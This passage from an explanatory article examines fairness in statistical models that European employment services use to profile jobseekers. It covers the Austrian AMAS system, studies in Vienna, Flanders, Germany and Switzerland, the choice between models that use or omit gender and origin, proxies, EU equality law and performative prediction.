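| Native-born | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Foreign-born | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet they fail all the other tests. The reason is arithmetic. Let u be the share of a group that becomes long-term unemployed, v the share of its flagged members who do, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. Then

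FPR = TPR × u/(1 − u) × (1 − v)/v

Calibration sets v to 0.8 in both groups here. Because the risk u is 0.32 in one group and 0.50 in the other, TPR and FPR can't both be equal across the groups. They could be only if the model predicted perfectly or both groups faced the same risk. Otherwise a service has to decide which measure matters most. Accuracy doesn't help it choose, because the model is right for 80 of the 100 people in each group.

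### Which errors cost people help

The allocation rule determines whether a wrong score hurts someone. Under the highest-risk-first rule, a high score brings help, so the worst error for a jobseeker is to go unflagged. In the example, the model misses half of the native-born people who become long-term unemployed, but only a fifth of the foreign-born people who do. Being wrongly flagged matters less, although lock-in can still harm jobseekers and some services make attendance compulsory.

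Now suppose the service sends everyone with a score of 0.8 to an outside provider and keeps its own courses for the others, much as a middle-band rule does at its upper end. Fifty foreign-born people lose access to the courses, 10 of whom would have found work in time, and so do 20 native-born people, 4 of whom would have found work in time. The scores are the same as before, but foreign-born people now bear more of the harm.

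Achterhold and colleagues add that the service and the jobseeker care about different errors. Supporting someone who doesn't need it costs the service money, while failing to support someone who does need it harms the jobseeker more. They count finding work as the positive outcome, so a "false positive" in their study is a person the model wrongly predicted would find work, who would therefore miss out on support.

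### The Austrian system

AMAS made two predictions. The short-term one was the chance that a person would work at least 90 days within seven months, and the long-term one was the chance of at least 180 days within two years. AMS planned to sort its clients into three groups:

- group A, with a short-term chance above 66%
- group C, with a long-term chance below 25%
- group B, everyone else

Group B was the main target for training and other programmes. Groups A and C would get less, and an outside provider would supervise group C. The reason AMS gave was that, in its experience, expensive programmes did not much improve the hiring chances of groups A and C (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*). The Flemish estimates for vocational training suggest the opposite for people with the poorest prospects.

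The groups also affected how AMS measured its own work. According to AMS staff slides (2020), the target for training effectiveness that year counted only the middle group. AMS had also suspended its target for the share of low-chance clients in programmes while it built up a new counselling service for them.

Holl and colleagues published the weights of a logistic regression for the short-term chance. The regression is a simplified version of the real system, which sorted past cases into cells by their characteristics. The regression's baseline is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, compulsory schooling only, a service job, steady past work, no earlier registrations and a home in the strongest type of region. His chance is 52%. The table gives the weights for some other characteristics and the chance of a person who differs from him only in that one.

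| Characteristic | Weight | Short-term chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Little work in the previous four years | −0.74 | 35% |
| Home in the region type with the largest penalty | −0.83 | 33% |

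The weights for women and non-EU citizens drew the most criticism, though they are among the smallest. Even a small weight can move someone across a cutoff. The man with one earlier registration has a 68% chance and goes into group A, while a woman with an otherwise identical file has a 65% chance and goes into group B, where she gets more help. At the lower cutoff, the weight could instead reduce the help women get by moving them from group B into group C. The published formula doesn't show how often this would happen, because group C depends on the long-term prediction.

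The model included care duties only for women. The documentation lists 81,000 possible combinations of characteristics, and including care duties for men would raise that to 108,000. The head of AMS defended the omission by saying that care duties had very little effect on men's job prospects in the data. AMS similarly defended the whole system, saying it captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

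The defence is partly right. A model that ignored the penalty women face would underestimate how much help they need, and if employers hold care duties against mothers but not fathers, an accurate prediction has to reflect that. But this justifies only the prediction, because AMS could have accepted every weight in the table and still sent more help to the people with the lowest chances.

Allhutter and colleagues also argue that the system only approximates the current labour market, and that its designers made value judgements when they chose the data, characteristics and targets. They say it presents unemployment as a result of personal characteristics and leaves out wider economic causes. Their main practical objection is that people who already face discrimination are more likely to end up in group C and get less support, which reinforces the inequality. In a separate dossier, *AMS Algorithm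 on trial*, Allhutter, Fischer and Mager (2020) say that the administrative data give a "specific and simplified view" of people's opportunities.

According to Achterhold and colleagues, Lopez's related 2019 criticism covers the law, the system's efficiency and intersectional discrimination, which affects people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The weights can produce this kind of discrimination, because a mother from outside the EU gets all three penalties. The formula gives her a 44% chance, compared with 52% for the man it starts from.

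AMS could point to good accuracy. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of their German study, cites the documentation for accuracy of 80% for both women and men. But as in the example of the 200 jobseekers, two groups can have equal accuracy and very unequal errors, so AMS can't tell from these figures whether it is wrongly withholding help from women or wrongly giving it to men. The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in 2020, and the dispute went to the courts.

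### Testing the model on young people in Vienna

Achterhold and colleagues describe their study as the first to test AMAS on data about real jobseekers. They used a survey of people aged 18 to 28 who registered in Vienna between April and September 2014. It included interviews shortly after registration and a year later, and was linked to administrative records. Achterhold and colleagues kept the 678 people under 25 and set aside 30% of them, about 200, for testing. They reconstructed the AMAS model for young adults from its published weights and compared it with a logistic regression trained on the Viennese data. AMAS could put young people only in group A or B, because AMS could not send them to the outside provider.

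The AMAS model was right for 67% of the young people in the test data and the new regression for 69%. Both did little better than predicting failure for everyone, which would have been right about 66% of the time because only 34% of young people in the data met the short-term target. Only half of the people the AMAS model placed in group A met the target, although the AMAS documentation had reported that 73% of such predictions were correct.

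The model rated young women too high, despite the criticism of its negative weight for women, because that weight of −0.14 belongs to the general model of 2018. The model for young adults gives women a positive weight of +0.20. For example, a man under 20 with a high-school education, a service job and no other penalties has a 65% chance and goes into group B, where he can get support. A woman with the same file has a 70% chance and goes into group A, where she gets less.

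The positive weight partly reflects a real difference. In the Viennese data, about 40% of young women found work, compared with 30% of young men. But the model exaggerated this difference. Its figures imply that it put about 21% of the women in the test data in group A and less than 2% of the men. The regression trained in Vienna put about 36% of women and 6% of men there. A high cutoff contributes to this effect because only people with the highest scores pass it, and a group with somewhat higher scores on average can make up most of them.

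Among people who did not meet the target, 21% of women and 2% of men were wrongly placed in group A, a gap of 19 percentage points. Women who needed support were therefore much more likely than men to miss out on it. These percentages represent only about 17 women and 2 men, though, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Achterhold and colleagues warn that women's higher success rate may be misleading, because women may take more short-term jobs. A three-month contract meets the AMAS target, so the service could withdraw support from women who will soon be unemployed again. The survey data can't show whether this happened, or separate people's prospects from the effect of any support that caseworkers gave them between the two interviews.

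The researchers then tried four ways of reducing the gap between women and men. Reweighing gives some training examples more influence than others so that gender and success are no longer related in the training data. Each example gets the weight

W = P(A) × P(Y) / P(A, Y)

which compares how common a combination would be if gender and success were unrelated with how common it really is. Here a man who found work counted 1.15 times and a woman who found work counted 0.85 times. Another method, fair representations, converts each person's file into a form that hides gender but keeps other useful information. Fair regression limits the link between gender and the score during training. Equalised odds leaves the model alone and adjusts its predictions afterwards, with a separate cutoff for each gender, so that both error rates are as similar as possible.

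The table gives the results in the test data. Each gap is the women's figure minus the men's, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in share placed in group A | Gap among people who found work | Gap among people who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| New regression | 69% | 30 | 40 | 23 |
| Regression with reweighing | 66% | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Regression with fair representations | 64% | 9 | 14 | 6 |
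| Fair regression | 66% | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| AMAS with equalised odds | 64% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Regression with equalised odds | 65% | 3 | −1 | 3 |

Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most of the corrections made the model fairer with little loss of accuracy. These figures support that, but accuracy is a weak test here, because a model that put nobody in group A would be about as accurate and have no gender gap.

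The equalised odds correction to AMAS also made things worse for some people. The share of people who needed support but were placed in group A rose from 7% to 11%. The reported figures imply that this error fell from about 19% to about 13% among women but rose from almost nothing to nearly 10% among men, so the gap shrank partly because more men lost support that they needed. These measures describe only the predictions, so they do not show whether such corrections reduce inequality in employment.

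### A model and a simple rule in Flanders

Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, asked whether a model discriminates more than the rule it replaces. Their data covered all 288,765 people who registered as new jobseekers in 2016. For each person, they had the output of a January 2018 version of the Flemish model and knew whether the person had found work lasting at least 28 days within six months. They compared the model with a lottery and with a rule that flagged everyone with little education. All three methods flagged 33.8% of jobseekers, so their results are comparable.

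*The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence* (Struyven, 2020) gives the results for discrimination, measured by the false positive rate. This is the share of people flagged as high-risk among those who found work, and it should be equal across groups.

| | Lottery | Everyone with little education | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for all jobseekers | 50.2% | 58.0% | 66.0% |
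| False positive rate, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| False positive rate, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Ratio of foreign to Belgian rate | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.63 |

The model is more accurate than the rule but, by this measure, more discriminatory. It didn't use origin as an input, but Kern and colleagues note that origin correlates strongly with inputs it did use, such as language skills. The model wrongly flagged fewer people of foreign origin than the rule did, 38.9% compared with 42.9%. The ratio still rose because the error fell much further among people of Belgian origin.

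The figures also make it possible to estimate the opposite error, the false negative rate. Because the lottery flags people at random, its accuracy depends only on the share u who failed to find work:

accuracy = 0.338u + 0.662(1 − u)

This was 51.5% for people of Belgian origin and 45.8% for people of foreign origin, so u was about 45% and 63%. Combining these shares with each group's accuracy and false positive rate under the other two methods gives approximate false negative rates.

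| Share missed among people who didn't find work | Everyone with little education | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian origin | 62% | 58% |
| Foreign origin | 52% | 31% |

The model therefore found many more of the people of foreign origin who needed help. Counsellors in Flanders give priority to people with the poorest chances, so those the model misses lose out, and it missed people of Belgian origin more often. The ratio of 2.6 would be a much more serious problem if flagged people faced checks and sanctions, or lost access to programmes under a middle-band rule. Struyven similarly argues that discrimination depends on whether the service supports jobseekers or monitors them.

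The size of the gap also depends on the cutoff. When the cutoff flags only a few people, most of them are of foreign origin and the ratio is at its highest. Struyven concludes that the Flemish service could have moved the cutoff to make the model either more accurate than the rule and no more discriminatory, or less discriminatory and equally accurate.

### How German models changed who qualified for help

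Kern and colleagues tested models on German records of 303,724 people and 643,690 spells of unemployment from 2010 to 2016. They used ordinary logistic regression, a penalised version that keeps the weights small, random forests and gradient boosting, and varied the inputs and training periods. They then applied three allocation rules to the risk scores. One selected the top 10%, another the top 25%, and the third, inspired by Austria, the middle 50%.

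In the records, Germans and non-Germans became long-term unemployed at similar rates, as did men and women. Most models also gave similar results for men and women, but not for Germans and non-Germans. Both highest-risk-first rules selected non-Germans less often than Germans, while the middle-band rule selected them considerably more often. The difference was largest for non-German men. As in Vienna, the models magnified small differences in actual risk.

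Among people who did become long-term unemployed, rules that selected the highest-risk people first missed non-Germans more often than Germans, while the middle-band rule missed non-Germans less often. Sparse records may be part of the reason. If a person's file contains little information, a model is less likely to move the score far from the average, so the person is more likely to end up in the middle. Kern and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They found that the gap in selection was smaller among people with the same schooling in the 2015 data, but schooling explained less of the gap in 2016.

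The German results look different from the Flemish ones, where the model flagged people of foreign origin too often. The German study defines the groups by nationality, and the Flemish study by origin. The Flemish target was also shorter, and people of foreign origin missed it much more often. In the German data, the gap reversed when the cutoff flagged more than a quarter of jobseekers, so that non-Germans got more flags than Germans. The Flemish study flagged about a third. With cutoffs stricter than 10%, the German selections became nearly balanced, but the strictest Flemish selections were the most unequal.

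The type of model also mattered. The three more advanced methods scored 0.76 to 0.77 for how well they ranked people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while ordinary logistic regression scored 0.72 in the 2015 data. The differences were bigger for smaller groups. When the service selected the top 25%, ordinary logistic regression lost the most accuracy for non-Germans, although it's the easiest model for a caseworker to understand. The penalised version was almost as simple and lost less accuracy.

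The middle-band rule also treated similar people alike less often than the highest-risk-first rules, which did so most of the time. Kern and colleagues measured this by comparing each person's result with the results of the five people whose files were most similar. One plausible reason for the difference is that a middle band has two cutoffs, so more people are close enough to one for a small difference in their files to change the outcome. So although the middle-band rule selected more non-Germans, its decisions about individuals were more arbitrary. Being in the middle band is also an advantage only if the programme works.

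Kern and colleagues suggest that a service should correct its models to be accurate for every group, rather than to select equal shares of each group. It could then deal with inequality openly when it allocates support. German law already says that employment support should improve women's chances and remove existing disadvantages, and a model that hid those disadvantages would make that harder. Removing gender and nationality from the inputs made little difference to the German models' overall performance.

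## Models that use group membership and models that leave it out

The German result doesn't settle whether a service should leave gender and nationality out of its model, because two equally accurate models can rank different people highest. That difference matters a great deal when a service has few training places.

### Aware, unaware and constrained models

An aware model takes the protected attribute as an input, and an unaware model doesn't. Let A be the protected attribute, such as gender, and X everything else in the file. As before, Y = 1 means that the person becomes long-term unemployed. With enough data, the two models estimate different things:

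- aware score: s(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)
- unaware score: s(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

A woman's aware score is the share of women with her file who become long-term unemployed. Her unaware score is the share among everyone with her file, men included. It is therefore an average of the aware scores, weighted by how many of the people with that file belong to each group:

s(x) = Σₐ P(A = a | X = x) × s(x, a)

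Suppose women with a certain file have a 55% risk and men with the same file have a 45% risk. If half the people with that file are women, a model that leaves out sex gives them all a score of 50%. If 80% are women, it gives them all 53%, so a man's score depends on the share of women among people with his file.

A constrained model is one whose scores have to meet a chosen fairness measure:

minimise the prediction error of s, subject to |gap(s)| ≤ c

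Here gap(s) is the difference between groups on the chosen measure, and c is the largest difference the service will tolerate. The fair regression that Achterhold and colleagues tried in Vienna applies such a limit to the covariance between gender and how far each person's file lies from the cutoff, with the goal that one gender's rate of placement in the high-chance group is at least 80% of the other's.

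The constraint restricts a model's scores but not its inputs, so a constrained model can be aware or unaware. The equalised odds method even requires each person's gender at the time of the decision, to apply the right cutoff. An unaware model does not necessarily meet any fairness measure. The Flemish model, for example, left out origin and still wrongly flagged people of foreign origin far more often than others.

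A constrained model can also shift scores in the opposite direction from an aware one. Suppose a service's unaware model gives women an average score of 53% and men 47%, and the service wants equal averages. A crude way to do this is to subtract 3 points from every woman's score and add 3 to every man's. A woman and a man with the same file, who both scored 50%, would then score 47% and 53%, whereas an aware model could have given them 55% and 45%.

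### Proxies

A proxy is an input that correlates with a protected attribute, such as gender, and so carries some of its influence. When a service removes gender from a model and refits it, the weights of the proxies change to compensate.

An invented case has only two inputs, gender and whether the person's last job was part-time. In the records, the risk is 30% for men whose last job was not part-time. A part-time last job adds 10 percentage points, and being a woman adds another 10. Women make up 80% of the people whose last job was part-time and 40% of the rest.

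| | Risk in the records | Unaware score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, part-time job | 50% | 48% |
| Man, part-time job | 40% | 48% |
| Woman, full-time job | 40% | 34% |
| Man, full-time job | 30% | 34% |

The aware model reproduces the risks in the records. In the unaware model, the weight of a part-time job rises from 10 points to 14:

10 + 10 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 14

The extra 4 points are the effect of gender, which the model now attributes to part-time work. The model overestimates the risk of the man with a part-time job because most people whose files match his are women. It underestimates the risk of the woman with a full-time job, and the highest-risk-first rule now places her after him, although their real risks are equal.

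The inputs to the German models include many possible proxies for gender, such as time spent in marginal employment (very small jobs), whether the last job was part-time, and the time worked in each of 14 industries. Kern and colleagues point out that if men and women have different work histories, a model will pick up different patterns for them whether or not gender is an input. The 2021 version of their study cites COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS doesn't take race as an input, but journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants.

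If a service also removed the proxies, it could lose useful information. In the invented case, part-time work adds 10 points of risk for both men and women, and a model without that input would not account for this. Bearth and colleagues reject using only inputs unrelated to gender or nationality because too many useful inputs correlate with these traits.

### The same record under two rules

Suppose a woman and a man with the same record apply for the last place on a course. The aware model puts her risk at 55% and his at 45%, while the unaware model puts both at 50%. The service could use the highest-risk-first rule or a middle-band rule that excludes anyone above 52%.

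| | Highest-risk-first | Anyone above 52% is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Aware model (woman 55%, man 45%) | The woman gets the place | The man gets the place |
| Unaware model (both 50%) | They draw lots | They draw lots |

The unaware model gives the woman an even chance of the place under both rules. The aware model scores her at 55% under both, which may be perfectly accurate, but she is certain to get the place under one rule and certain to miss it under the other. If the course cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, giving the place to the man instead also does less good, because her risk would fall by about 14 points and his by about 11.

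The unaware model gives equal treatment here only because half of the people with this record are women. If 80% were women, the unaware score would be 53% for both applicants, and the 52% cutoff would exclude both. The man would then lose his chance of the place because most people with his record are women, although the risk for men with that record is only 45%.

### The case for leaving gender or origin out

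Supporters of unaware models, which leave out group membership, argue that equal treatment means giving the same score to people with the same record. Critics respond that when employers discriminate, people with the same record can have different job prospects, so giving them the same score ignores a difference in need.

Supporters of leaving group membership out also say that nobody should be marked down for belonging to a group. A woman without children, for example, could get a worse predicted chance of work because of how employers treated mothers in the past. However, any statistical model judges individuals by the records of others like them. In the published Austrian formula, being 50 or over had five times the weight of being a woman, and people can't choose their age either. Gender and origin are still special, because employers' discrimination on these grounds caused part of the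 difference in the records, and the state shouldn't add to it. This argument is strongest when a poor score means less help. Under the highest-risk-first rule, a woman whom the model marks down moves up the queue, and a man with the same record who now comes after her has the complaint instead.

Leaving gender out of the model also gives a service partial legal protection. The service can't easily be accused of treating someone worse because of their gender, but EU law also covers neutral criteria that put one group at a disadvantage. A service that keeps no data on gender or origin may also struggle to defend itself, because it can't show how its model affects each group.

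The last argument is about public trust. A service that leaves such variables out avoids disputes like the one over the Austrian weights. But critics could attack those weights only because AMS's documentation showed them. An unaware model spreads the influence of gender over many proxies, where it's harder to see and contest. Bearth and colleagues cite research linking acceptance of algorithms to people's understanding of the decisions, which is a reason to prefer a visible weight. An unaware model can also lose the public's trust suddenly when an audit finds large gaps between groups.

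### The case for using them

The main argument for using group membership is that the model then measures need more accurately. In theory this is right, because an extra input can't make the best possible prediction worse. In practice the improvement can be tiny. Kern and colleagues trained every German model twice, once with gender and nationality and once without. The table shows results for models trained on records from 2010 to 2014 and tested on people who became unemployed in 2015. On the ranking measure, guessing scores 0.5.

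| Model | Ranking, without | Ranking, with | Long-term unemployed found in the top 25%, without | Found in the top 25%, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.716 | 50.3% | 50.7% |
| Penalised regression | 0.761 | 0.761 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.764 | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.774 | 0.774 | 56.7% | 57.0% |

Gradient boosting identified 6 more of every 100 people who became long-term unemployed than ordinary logistic regression did. Adding gender and nationality to the models identified at most 0.4 more per 100. The 2016 results are similar, and when the models used only the most recent year of records, adding the two attributes sometimes made them slightly worse. Adding them also made almost no difference to how often the models treated people with similar files alike.

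Gender and nationality probably added little to the predictions for two reasons. Many of the models' 157 other predictors carry some information about them, and the groups' actual rates of long-term unemployment were similar. An employment service with a short questionnaire, or one in a country with larger gaps between groups, might gain more from including gender and nationality. Kern and colleagues pooled the models with and without these attributes in their fairness results, so we can't tell whether the two kinds selected the same people.

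Supporters of aware models also want to correct risks that an unaware model underestimates. In the invented case, the woman with a full-time job has a real risk of 40%, but the unaware model gives her a score of 34%. Adding gender as an input corrects the score. The accuracy of the correction depends on the records used to build the model. The Austrian model for young adults was aware, but it still rated young women in Vienna too high.

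Group membership could matter more for choosing a programme than for predicting risk. Bearth and colleagues give the example of courses that teach only the local language. Native speakers gain nothing from them and may stay unemployed longer, so giving natives and foreigners equal shares of the places would be absurd. This is a good argument against requiring equal shares in every programme, but a weaker one for using nationality, because the employment service can test how well people speak the language.

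A service needs to know people's gender and origin to audit its model, but the model doesn't have to use them as inputs. The service can keep this information in a separate file and compare error rates across groups once a year. Auditing is therefore a reason to collect the data, but not a reason to prefer a model that uses it.

### Removing group influence from the assignments

Bearth and colleagues developed a constrained method that works on programme assignments. A service could instead correct only its predictions, but people with equal predictions can still get different programmes if the assignment rule also uses factors that differ between groups, such as earnings.

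They used the Swiss records from 2003 and kept 64,262 people in German-speaking cantons. The protected attributes were gender and nationality (Swiss or foreign), which together gave four groups. A causal forest, the method that Cockx and colleagues used in Flanders, estimated how many months each person would work in the next 31 months under each programme. These estimates used gender and nationality, but the small decision tree that then assigned the programmes used only age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree.

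The method replaces each of these facts with the person's rank within their own group. For earnings e and group g, the rank is

r = F_g(e)

where F_g(e) is the share of group g that earned e or less. A foreign woman who earned more than 60% of foreign women gets the same rank as a Swiss man who earned more than 60% of Swiss men, even if he earned twice as much. The ranks run evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, so a tree that splits people by their earnings rank sends the same share of each group to each side.

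A tree made of ranks is hard for a caseworker to read, so Bearth and colleagues convert each cutoff back into ordinary units. If the tree splits at a rank of 0.4, the cutoff might be 45,000 francs for Swiss men and 22,000 for foreign women (these amounts are invented). Each group then has its own tree, with the same structure but different cutoffs. In the Swiss case, people under about 31 generally got computer courses. Older people got computer courses if their past earnings were above their group's cutoff, and vocational training otherwise.

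When a tree uses a yes-or-no fact, such as having a degree, many people share the same value and the tree may need to split them. Bearth and colleagues do this at random. For example, 80% of the people in a group who are exactly at the cutoff might go one way and 20% the other. Two people with identical files in the same group can therefore get different programmes.

To measure how strongly programmes depend on group membership, they use Cramér's V:

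V = √(χ² / (N(C − 1)))

χ² measures how far the number of people from each group in each programme differs from the number expected if all groups were assigned to that programme at the same rate. N is the number of people, and C is the number of groups or the number of programmes, whichever is smaller. V is 0 when programme and group are unrelated and 1 when group membership determines the programme. The table gives the results for people whose records were not used to build the trees.

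| Assignment | Months in work out of 31 | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that uses gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that leaves them out | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Same tree, with only the estimated outcomes adjusted | 17.88 | 0.248 |
| Tree with age, earnings and degree adjusted | 17.88 | 0.087 |
| Tree with both kinds of adjustment | 17.88 | 0.077 |
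| Each person's best programme, no tree | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Each person's best programme, estimates adjusted | 18.15 | 0.028 |

Leaving out gender and nationality removed less than half of the link between these traits and the programme people were assigned to. Adjusting only the estimated outcomes barely weakened the link, because the decision tree still sorted people by age, earnings and degrees, which differ across the groups. Adjusting those three variables weakened it much more.

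Removing the influence of group membership reduced employment very little. The fully adjusted tree led to 0.027 fewer months of work per person than the tree that used gender and nationality, which is less than one day in two and a half years. But this was about three quarters of the benefit of targeting, because even the best tree beat assigning everyone to a computer course by only 0.036 months. Targeting mattered more over the last twelve months of the data, when the tree that used gender and nationality beat the uniform computer course by 0.12 months and the fully adjusted tree kept about 0.10 months of that gain.

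The average loss was less than a day, but it was spread unevenly. Compared with the tree that left out gender and nationality, about 5% of people ended up in a programme that was worse for them and another 5% in a better one. The 185 people hit hardest lost an average of 2.2 months of work. The people affected in either direction were about 42 years old on average, compared with 36 for everyone else, and had earned about 27,000 francs a year, compared with 44,000.

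Leaving out gender and nationality also increased the disparity between groups when Bearth and colleagues measured work over other periods. V rose from 0.263 to 0.379 when they counted only work in the second year, and from 0.252 to 0.354 for the last twelve months. Without the two attributes, the trees probably relied more on proxies such as earnings, which can separate the groups sharply even in a tree with only a few splits. The fully adjusted trees reduced V to 0.016 and 0.029, respectively.

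These results have major limitations. The method adjusts each fact separately, so combinations of age, earnings and degrees can still reveal a person's group. That is probably why V stayed at 0.077 in the main results, slightly worse than the caseworkers' 0.065. The simulated policies all gave everyone a programme, whereas the caseworkers left about three quarters of people without one, so the large gap in months of work between the caseworkers and the trees is weak evidence about which of them chooses better. When places are scarce, giving a place to one group takes it from another, and the loss from equal access could be much larger or smaller than it was here.

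### What European equality law allows

The main EU law on gender in this field is Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of men and women in employment. It covers access to vocational guidance, training and retraining, and it applies to public bodies, including public employment services.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their sex than another person in a comparable situation. A service does this if a man loses a training place to a woman with the same record because the model adds points for being a woman, or if a woman is dropped because those points push her over a cutoff. An accurate statistic is probably not a defence. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different prices. The case concerned insurance, but its reasoning makes it harder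 for a service to defend using group membership in a model on the grounds of accuracy.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. Unlike direct discrimination, it can generally be justified if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. An unaware model that uses part-time work as an input could fall under this rule. Preventing long-term unemployment is clearly a legitimate aim, so a dispute would probably be about whether the model is necessary. A woman who was not assigned to training could argue that another model would have worked almost as well with a smaller gap between men and women. She would need evidence like the Swiss results, where the difference between models was less than a day of work.

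Replacing the protected attribute with a deliberately chosen proxy doesn't avoid direct discrimination. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, an electricity company in Bulgaria had placed meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district. The EU Court of Justice held that this practice is direct discrimination if the company adopted it for reasons related to ethnic origin, even though it applied to everyone in the district.

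Positive action is the main exception. Article 157(4) of the EU's founding treaty allows member states to give "specific advantages" to the underrepresented sex, or to prevent or compensate for disadvantages in people's careers. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred equally qualified women for posts where they were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference that could give way if a particular man had stronger reasons in his favour. In *Badeck* (2000), the case closest to training, it accepted a rule in Hesse that reserved at least half of certain public training places for women, partly because men could still train in the private sector.

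By analogy, a service has the best chance of defending extra priority for women if it adopts the priority openly to make up for a known disadvantage and lets caseworkers depart from it for individual men. A weight that software fits to past records is not such a measure, even if it helps women. Positive action also can't justify excluding a woman because her aware score is above 52%. So in the example of the last training place, the service might be able to defend the woman's advantage under the highest-risk-first rule but would have great difficulty defending her exclusion under the other rule.

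The Austrian model would raise a similar question because it counts care duties only for women, so fathers who bring up children alone get no credit for the same difficulty. In *Lommers* (2002), the Court allowed a Dutch ministry to reserve subsidised nursery places for its female staff, but only if men who looked after children on their own had access on the same terms. It also warned that such measures can reinforce the traditional division of roles.

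In the EU, an employment service using the fair trees of Bearth and colleagues would probably have to defend them as positive action. The trees use different earnings cutoffs for men and women to achieve equal shares for the two groups, so a man and a woman with the same age, degree and earnings can end up in different programmes because of their sex.

Directive 2000/43/EC sets similar rules for racial or ethnic origin. It prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, covers vocational training and allows positive action, but it does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. Article 5 of Regulation 492/2011 partly fills this gap by entitling a citizen of one member state who looks for work in another to the same help from its employment offices as the country's own nationals. The Austrian formula gave citizens of other EU countries a weight of +0.16. This weight raises the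 estimated chance of finding work soon from 64%, just below the upper cutoff, to 68%. A person with that estimate moves from the middle group into the top group and gets less help than an Austrian with the same file.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act's rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. The new *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards for people's rights. Article 10 of the 2024 Act already contained a similar permission. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary. A model that assigns people to training courses is probably a high-risk system, because the Act's list includes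 systems that assign people to vocational training institutions.

Special categories include ethnic origin and health but not gender, so a service doesn't need this permission to compare its errors for men and women. The permission matters most for ethnic origin, which many services don't record. Article 4a would allow the provider of an unaware model to check whether it wrongly flags people of foreign origin more often, and to correct it if so. The article doesn't let a service rank jobseekers by ethnic origin, and the general rules on personal data still apply.

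## How allocation changes the data the model learns from

Checking a model for bias once isn't enough, because the service has to retrain it as the labour market changes. By then the records include people who got or were refused job training because of the old model's scores, so the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank's prediction is self-confirming because the bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also be self-defeating, as when an employment service trains a woman because her predicted risk of staying unemployed is high, and she finds work as a result.

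Employment services use risk scores to help prevent the unemployment they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, gives the similar example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. Accuracy is then an odd goal, and Kim and Perdomo (2022) call it potentially "paradoxical" in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. The better the training works, the more often people with high risk scores find work, and the less accurate the model appears.

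Perdomo and colleagues express this in formulas. Let θ be the model's weights, Z one person's file and outcome, and ℓ(Z; θ) the model's error for that person, such as the squared difference between score and outcome. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the service uses. Here D(θ) stands for the data that result when the service acts on model θ. Then:

- performative risk: PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)
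- retraining: θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)
- stable point: θ_S is the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)
- optimal point: θ_O is the θ that minimises PR(θ)

Performative risk is a model's average error on the data its own use produces. Retraining finds the best model for the data produced by using the current model, and at a stable point it returns the same model. The optimal point is the model with the lowest performative risk.

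Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for jobseekers. Suppose half of them have a 60% risk and half a 40% risk before the service uses any model. Suppose also that high scores do harm, perhaps because caseworkers give up on people who have them. Every 10 points a score is above 50% raises the real risk by 2 points, and every 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2 points.

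The first model gives the high-risk half a score of 60%, and 62% of them become long-term unemployed. The retrained model gives them 62%, and the actual rate rises to 62.4%. After a few more rounds, both the score and the actual rate settle at 62.5%. The prediction is then correct, partly because it influenced the outcome.

The optimal point is a score of 66.7%, although the real risk is then only 63.3%. This model has a slightly lower average error because its exaggerated scores push people's risks further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here means the most predictable result, which can be a worse one for jobseekers.

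Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

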